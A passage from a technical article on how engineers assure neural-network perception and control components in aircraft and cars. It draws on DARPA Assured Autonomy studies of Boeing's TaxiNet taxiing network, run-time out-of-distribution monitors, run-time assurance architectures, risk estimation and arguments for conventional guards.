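| Evenly spread sample of the same conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

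Retraining made the network's performance consistent through the day, but improving it in one place could make it worse elsewhere. The version trained with extra images of the crossing did better there and worse along the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the researchers further trained the network that had scored 82%, using an image set enlarged by a fifth. Adding images of general conditions raised its score to 85%, but adding images of the crossing lowered it to 73%. Engineers who fix one failure therefore have to repeat the other tests.

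Fremont and colleagues call a 14% failure rate clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet was a simple prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy. Engineers also can't use the rate to predict failures in service, because the researchers chose the mix of weather and starting positions for testing rather than measuring it at an airport. Even if 4,000 independent random runs had produced no failures, engineers could have ruled out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one run in 1,300.

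### Estimating confidence in a network's output

A network that estimates distance gives a single number with no indication of how reliable it is. Asaadi, Denney and Pai, whose work Assured Autonomy funded, added a second model to predict the network's error, an approach they first presented in 2019 in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*. The second model applies Gaussian process regression to images for which the true distance, and hence the error, is known. It predicts the error on a new image from the errors on similar ones, and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. Engineers can use the predictions and standard deviations to calculate the probability that the error stays within a given limit, which supports a claim about the network's accuracy.

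As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that engineers initially expect errors around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 meter, and that the network's error on one known image was 0.4 meters. If k is the correlation between the errors on the known image and a new one, the predicted error for the new image is 0.4k meters, with a standard deviation of √(1 − k²) meters.

| Correlation k | Predicted error | Standard deviation | Probability of an error under 1 meter |
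|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (similar image) | 0.36 m | 0.44 m | 93% |
| 0.2 (unfamiliar image) | 0.08 m | 0.98 m | 69% |

The unfamiliar image has the smaller predicted error, but only because the model has so little data relevant to it. With no data, the probability would be 68%, so the 69% comes almost entirely from the engineers' starting assumption. The large standard deviation indicates this lack of data.

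In the aviation example, the network had about 100 layers and more than two million parameters, and its training images showed a runway at noon in clear weather. The researchers built the error model from 600 flight simulator images of clear and overcast noons. On other images from these conditions, 68% of the actual errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction and 91% within two. A normal distribution would give 68% and 95%, so errors beyond two standard deviations were nearly twice as common as the model implied. The model's uncertainty was noticeably higher for images of fog and of 6 p.m., as it should be for unfamiliar conditions. But it was also high for about the first 350 images of a run at clear noon, and some of the errors fell outside even this wider range. The researchers suspect that their 600 images covered the training conditions too thinly.

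The paper acknowledges other weaknesses. Gaussian processes work poorly with data as complex as images, so the error model compares a compressed version of the features that the network extracts. Compression may discard something important, and very different images may have similar features. If the network confuses a shadow with a centerline, the error model could make the same mistake. The paper also has no accuracy requirement to check against and does not yet connect errors in the network's estimates to the aircraft's chance of straying too far.

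Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, made that connection. They found that Gaussian processes needed too much computation to run on images, so they used 280 decision trees instead. The trees' outputs feed a dynamic Bayesian network, a probability model that tracks the aircraft's likely position over time. In one scenario, the model gave a probability of about 95% that the aircraft was within 2 meters of the centerline. They reject the claim of safe taxiing once the modeled probability of being farther out reaches 30%, so the claim can stand when the probability of being within 2 meters is only slightly above 70%. They chose the 30% threshold partly by engineering judgment, to avoid stopping the aircraft too often.

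The probability model helped most in conditions where the vision network performed worst. The researchers took a network trained on clear mornings and afternoons and tested it under an overcast sky at 12:15 p.m. When the aircraft was more than 2 meters off the line, the network's own estimate detected this in only 1% of cases, while the probability model detected it in 99%. However, the model raised false alarms in 20% of the cases where the aircraft was within the limit, while the network raised none. Asaadi and colleagues describe themselves as "cautiously optimistic" and their validation as "admittedly not exhaustive". They also had difficulty obtaining enough useful data. The model's decision trees also learn from images, so the model is partly a learned component and needs its own evidence.

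### Attaching results to claims

Proofs, simulations and error estimates support claims at different levels, and an assurance case has to connect them. *Assurance Case Patterns for Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Neural Networks* (Kaur, Ivanov and colleagues, 2020), written at the University of Pennsylvania with Assured Autonomy funding, offers two templates for this. Both divide the claim that the real system is safe into a claim about a model of the system and a claim that the model is accurate enough.

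The holistic pattern analyzes the network and the rest of the system together. In its example, a small network uses a laser scanner to steer a one-tenth-scale car down a hallway. The verifier Verisig proves that the modeled car never touches a wall. The model assumes low speed, a known hallway and a noise-free scanner, so the proof applies to the real car only as far as those assumptions hold.

The modular pattern, which suits large vision networks better, involves analyzing the network separately from the rest of the system. In its example, a car must brake for a stationary vehicle on a desert highway. Beyond 30 meters, only a camera and a neural network can detect the vehicle. Analysts first assume that the network never misses the vehicle and use a conventional tool to search the rest of the system for failures. They must then show that the assumption is true. The proposed evidence comes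 from testing a simplified, two-dimensional stand-in for the network and checking the stand-in's errors on the real network. Nobody has shown that the stand-in reveals every error of the real network, so Kaur and colleagues mark this claim as undeveloped. They present both cases as illustrations and do not argue that either system is safe.

The modular pattern works only if the evidence matches the assumption. Suppose engineers prove that an aircraft stays on the runway as long as the network's error never exceeds half a meter. An estimate that the error is below half a meter with 95% probability does not satisfy that condition. They would need either a proof that allows for occasional large errors or something on the aircraft that catches those errors.

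### NASA's list of evidence

NASA later compiled a broader list to inform the Federal Aviation Administration and industry standards. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) deals mainly with feedforward networks trained in advance on labeled examples and not changed in service. Ganesh Pai, one of its 14 authors, also wrote the two Assured Autonomy papers on confidence, with Asaadi and Denney. NASA funded the report.

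Agogino and colleagues call for formal checks of robustness, statistical models of performance, and simulations that search for failures, all of which resemble the Assured Autonomy work. They also call for evidence from before and after these stages. Before training, developers should define the conditions in which the component will operate, and show that their data are accurate and represent those conditions. This check could reveal, before anyone runs a simulation, that a training set has too few images of runway crossings. After training, developers convert the network into software for the aircraft's computer, and they should test it again to confirm that it still performs as well. Agogino and colleagues recommend including real-world data in these tests where possible, because a network can exploit errors in a simulator and then do worse in service.

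Agogino and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't readily trace high-level requirements to the data and internal workings of a vision network, or relate its performance scores to safety objectives. They do not consider their list comprehensive, and they leave open how much evidence a component would need, given how serious the consequences of its failure could be.

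## Monitoring and guarding learned components in operation

Proofs and tests completed before deployment offer little evidence about how a network will handle a camera image unlike any the engineers used. Assured Autonomy therefore also paid for software that runs while the vehicle is moving, to flag unfamiliar inputs, override a network that malfunctions and update the assurance case as conditions change. ARCOS does not appear among the funders of this work, though two participants in its CLARISSA project later argued that safety should depend mainly on such safeguards.

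### Assurance monitors

An assurance monitor checks during operation whether a vehicle can still rely on a learned component. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes Vanderbilt's monitors, which check the component's inputs. Before deployment, engineers collect a separate set of calibration images under the same conditions as the training images and score how unusual each one is compared with the training set. In operation, the monitor scores every new image the same way and calculates the share of calibration scores that are at least as high. This share is the p-value, and a low p-value triggers an alarm.

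For example, suppose there are 99 calibration images and four of them score at least as high as the new image. The usual formula counts the new image as well:

p = (4 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.05

Cai and Koutsoukos leave out the added ones and would get 4/99, or about 0.04. The difference shrinks as the calibration set grows.

If the new image comes from the same conditions as the calibration images, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100, so it has a 5% chance of ranking in the top five. An alarm set at 0.05 will therefore go off for at most 5% of ordinary images, however the engineers calculate the scores. This doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch dangerous images. A monitor that scored images at random would also have a 5% false alarm rate, and it would catch only 5% of the dangerous images. Even a good score measures how unfamiliar an image is, and a network can misread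 a familiar scene or handle an unfamiliar one well.

The researchers tried two ways of scoring how unfamiliar an image is. The first uses a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Because the network learned from only the training images, it tends to reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly, and the reconstruction error is the score. The second uses a network that learns to map the training images close to a single point, and the score is a new image's distance from that point. Both monitors are learned components themselves, and Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that the monitors' errors may also differ on unfamiliar images.

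At a 5% false-alarm rate, a monitor checking 20 camera images a second would raise about one false alarm every second. The monitor therefore combines several p-values, from successive images or from several reconstructions of one image. It converts each p-value p into a factor εp^(ε−1), multiplies the factors, and averages the product over all ε from 0 to 1. At ε = 0.5, ten p-values of 0.01 contribute a factor of 5 each and multiply to almost 10 million, while ten p-values of 0.5 contribute about 0.7 each and multiply to 0.03. In ordinary conditions each factor averages 1, so the product seldom becomes large. This reasoning requires independent p-values, but successive video frames look alike, so the exact guarantee does not hold for the combined alarm.

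In the main test, a simulated car braked for a stopped vehicle, using a network trained to estimate distance in light rain or none. The rain exceeded the training range in 92 of 200 runs. The monitors detected all 92 and raised false alarms in at most two of the other 108 runs, depending on the settings. The average delay before an alarm was between 0.6 and 1 second, in which a car at the test's starting speeds travels roughly 15 to 30 meters. The researchers searched for alarm settings that kept the delay short but do not describe checking those settings on separate runs, so the reported error rates may be too low.

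In another test, black lines painted on the road misled a self-driving network. The monitors raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. In the other 36, the alarm marked something unfamiliar that did not cause a crash. Photographs from a Boeing airport data set were harder to monitor, according to Koutsoukos's undated slides, *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. The monitor's training images contained airplanes and ground vehicles, and people were the unfamiliar objects. Given one random example with a person and one without, the monitor would rate the one with the person as more unusual about 85% of the time. That is well short of what an aircraft would need if the monitor were its only protection for people on a taxiway.

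### Surrounding the network with conventional software

Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, started from the problem that no test could rule out unintended behavior in a network. Code coverage does not help, and *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) added that formal methods could not yet rule it out either. With Assured Autonomy funding, Collins put the network inside a "run-time assurance" architecture. Monitors check for unsafe behavior, and when they find it, control passes to a simpler backup that engineers can verify by conventional means. The network may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture is supposed to stop it from endangering the aircraft.

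The design follows F3269-17, a standard for unmanned aircraft with functions too complex to verify directly. Similar protection already exists for human pilots. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives the example of Auto GCAS, conventional software without machine learning that takes over from the pilot when necessary to avoid hitting the ground. The paper calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced control systems, until engineers can prove the properties of neural networks.

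Collins demonstrated the architecture on Boeing's taxiing network. Three conventional monitors make their own estimates of the aircraft's distance from the centerline, using GPS, image processing that detects the painted line, and inertial sensors. One program selects the estimate with the highest confidence, and another keeps the aircraft at normal speed, slows it or halts it. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. Another monitor checks whether the images resemble the training data, so that the aircraft can resume after a temporary stop. The team generated the two decision programs from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness.

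The team used badly trained networks to provoke failures. One was trained only on morning images and run at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon images and run at noon. Cofer shows the monitors intervening to keep the aircraft safe in both cases, but gives no failure rates. The proofs cover the logic of the decision programs, so the safety case also needs evidence that the position estimates are accurate.

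The approach suits taxiing because GPS and inertial sensors can measure an aircraft's position without a neural network. Cofer asked whether engineers can always define monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They could for avoiding other aircraft in flight, the program's next problem, because the other aircraft broadcasts its position by radio. Cofer's *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a network and a backup planner that each propose a route. Conventional software predicts where both aircraft will go and selects a plan that keeps them far enough apart. The tests included an intentionally defective network. A formal verifier also found that Boeing's network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, the kind of fault the backup is meant to handle.

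### Trials on an aircraft and an underwater vehicle

By January 2020, when DARPA reported on the first phase of Assured Autonomy, teams had also tried their tools on real vehicles. Berkeley, Collins and a third contractor, SGT, worked with Boeing on a small test aircraft. During a taxiing exercise, the software detected an obstacle and steered the aircraft around it. When the testers obscured the camera's view or added noise to it, the software stopped the aircraft until it could continue safely.

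Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle that inspected equipment on the seafloor without a prior map. With learned components, the vehicle needed only basic guidance instead of detailed instructions, and it completed in one mission work that typically takes several. DARPA reported significant savings in time and energy. These are mainly performance gains, which are weak evidence that the monitoring would prevent an accident.

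DARPA did not report the number of trials, missed hazards or false alarms for either vehicle. The demonstrations show that the tools could run on real equipment and respond correctly to staged problems, but an evaluator could not derive a failure rate from them. Sandeep Neema, the program manager, said that "important work needs to be done in subsequent phases" before the technologies would be eligible for real-world deployment. The second phase was to make the tools more mature, extend them to larger systems and more hazards, help them cope better with changing surroundings, and improve the vehicles' responses when something went wrong.

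### Updating the assurance case during operation

Vanderbilt's risk estimator, ReSonAte (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021), estimates how much a vehicle's risk has changed, which a monitor's alarm alone does not show. The vehicle needs this information to re-evaluate a dynamic assurance case as it operates and determine which claims still hold. Assured Autonomy and the Air Force Research Laboratory supported the work.

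Engineers first draw a bow-tie diagram, which traces how a common event could lead to an accident and which barriers could stop it. In the researchers' simulated car, the event is a pedestrian or another vehicle in the road. The driving network is one barrier, since it should slow the car in time. If it fails, automatic emergency braking based on radar is the next. The expected number of collisions per minute is

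λ = f × (1 − b₁) × (1 − b₂)

where f is how often obstacles appear per minute, and b₁ and b₂ are the probabilities that the network and the emergency brakes succeed. The chance of at least one collision in t minutes is 1 − e^(−λt). With invented figures and one obstacle per minute:

| Conditions | Network succeeds | Emergency brakes succeed | Collisions per minute | Chance of a collision within a minute |
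|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 95% | 90% | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| Glare and heavy rain | 60% | 70% | 0.12 | 11% |

The network's probability of success depends partly on the assurance monitor's output. Hartsell and colleagues estimated this relationship by recording whether the network slowed the car in time in 300 simulations. The estimate helps show how dangerous an unfamiliar image is, at least in conditions like those simulated. If the estimated risk exceeds a preset limit, the corresponding goal in the assurance case no longer holds, and the vehicle carries out a contingency plan. A car might stop, and an underwater vehicle might surface.

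In 608 simulated drives, many with bad weather or camera faults, the car averaged 0.83 collisions per minute. ReSonAte's changing estimates fitted the collisions better than even a constant rate calculated afterwards from those same collisions. Estimates above one collision per minute tended to be too high. A car fit for public roads would crash so rarely that random simulations might record no accidents, and Hartsell and colleagues leave methods for finding rare combinations of conditions to future work. Their formula also assumes that the barriers fail independently once the conditions are known.

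The risk calculation takes only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs raised the time for each cycle from 24 to 217 milliseconds. That is an overhead of about 800% of the network's own running time, compared with DARPA's illustrative first-phase target of 50%.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's argument for guards

Bloomfield and Rushby, who both took part in CLARISSA, think that no amount of monitoring makes a learned component trustworthy enough for the most critical uses. They give their reasons in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025). DARPA funded the report through ANSR, the successor program that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

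Their argument begins with the limits of testing. A catastrophic failure in a commercial aircraft must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If a system runs for n hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will survive another n hours is about even. Testing alone would therefore take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Aviation avoids this because engineers understand the design of conventional software well enough to be confident that it has few faults or none. If they are 95% confident that a system has no faults, they can expect about 10n more hours without failure after the first n. A manufacturer can then test for 10,000 hours to justify the first 100,000 hours of service, and use that experience to justify the next period.

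Nobody understands how a large network works well enough to be confident in it before testing. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the assurance case should put as little trust as possible in the network and rely on a guard, a simpler component that limits or overrides it. The guard only has to check that the system is safe in the situations that actually arise, not in every situation the network could face. Their clearest example is an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a fixed region. Conventional navigation can detect when the aircraft is about to leave, and conventional guidance can turn it back, whatever the network does.

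This is the principle behind the Collins architecture, and it has the same difficulty with perception. In a self-driving car, a guard can check a planned maneuver against a map of nearby people and vehicles. But the map usually comes from learned perception, and if that misses a pedestrian, the guard will approve a maneuver that hits them. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept switching her classification among vehicle, bicycle and other categories, and never correctly predicted her path.

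A guard that detects obstacles by radar and responds with emergency braking can avoid learned perception. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby consider strong assurance feasible for such a guard in a narrow setting, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. The guard does not address most other hazards, and braking hard for a false alarm can cause a rear-end collision. They suggest placing a separate learned safety system between the main system and the brakes. If the main system classified an object ahead as a cardboard box and planned to drive over it, the safety system could change lanes before the radar triggered an emergency stop.

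The overall safety claim would still depend on the conventional brakes. The learned layer would only have to make emergency stops rare, which is a much easier claim to support. Engineers can't multiply the failure rates of two learned systems, because both may fail on the same difficult scene. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands will fail together once in 100 million only if their failures are independent, and Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to establish that by testing. Under their proposal, the car would still depend on learned perception, or on another guard that engineers have yet to design, for hazards that the brakes can't address, such as a collision from the side.

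Guards can also keep a system from completing its task, which matters particularly to the military. *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), DARPA's solicitation for the program of that name, says that Assured Autonomy produced monitoring and recovery methods that keep systems safe, but that frequent use of the fallback compromises the mission. For example, a reconnaissance drone that turns back at every unfamiliar street stays safe but gathers no information. Improving learned components is therefore useful even when the guard is perfect, which is why DARPA funded new kinds of them.

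### Can confidence in the component itself be enough?

Asaadi and colleagues view the component more favorably and include their confidence estimates for the taxiing network in a dynamic assurance case. The disagreement is partly about how much confidence a decision requires. A 70% probability of being near the centerline may be a sensible threshold for letting a slow aircraft continue, but it is far short of one failure in a billion hours. Asaadi and colleagues also list assurance of their own method as future work, and until someone provides it, their figures can't replace a guard where a mistake could be fatal. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a system may, as it operates, adjust its confidence in lesser claims, such as whether a car keeps one meter away from pedestrians.

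The case against trusting learned components is weaker for small networks. Cofer thinks networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could meet even the strictest aviation requirements, with help from formal proofs or extremely dense testing. Bloomfield and Rushby also accept that formal methods can verify such networks. They object to the large networks used for perception, which they say are too big to verify and have no formal specification. Verifiers can now handle much larger networks, which partly answers the objection about size, but perception networks still lack a formal specification.

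CLARISSA's participants have continued to work on assuring AI-based systems. Robert Stroud of Adelard covered the subject in a talk on May 6, 2026, *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*, along with the history of safety cases and their use in the nuclear industry. Bloomfield and Rushby's position paper of October 2025, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, which City St George's and SRI partly funded, urges engineers to pursue the "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". They want regulators to require or encourage external monitoring, diverse components and fail-safe mechanisms in high-risk systems. They allow guards that use AI, and call for research into AI-based checkers that are "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". To demonstrate this for a guard with learned perception, engineers would again need evidence about how often a neural network fails.
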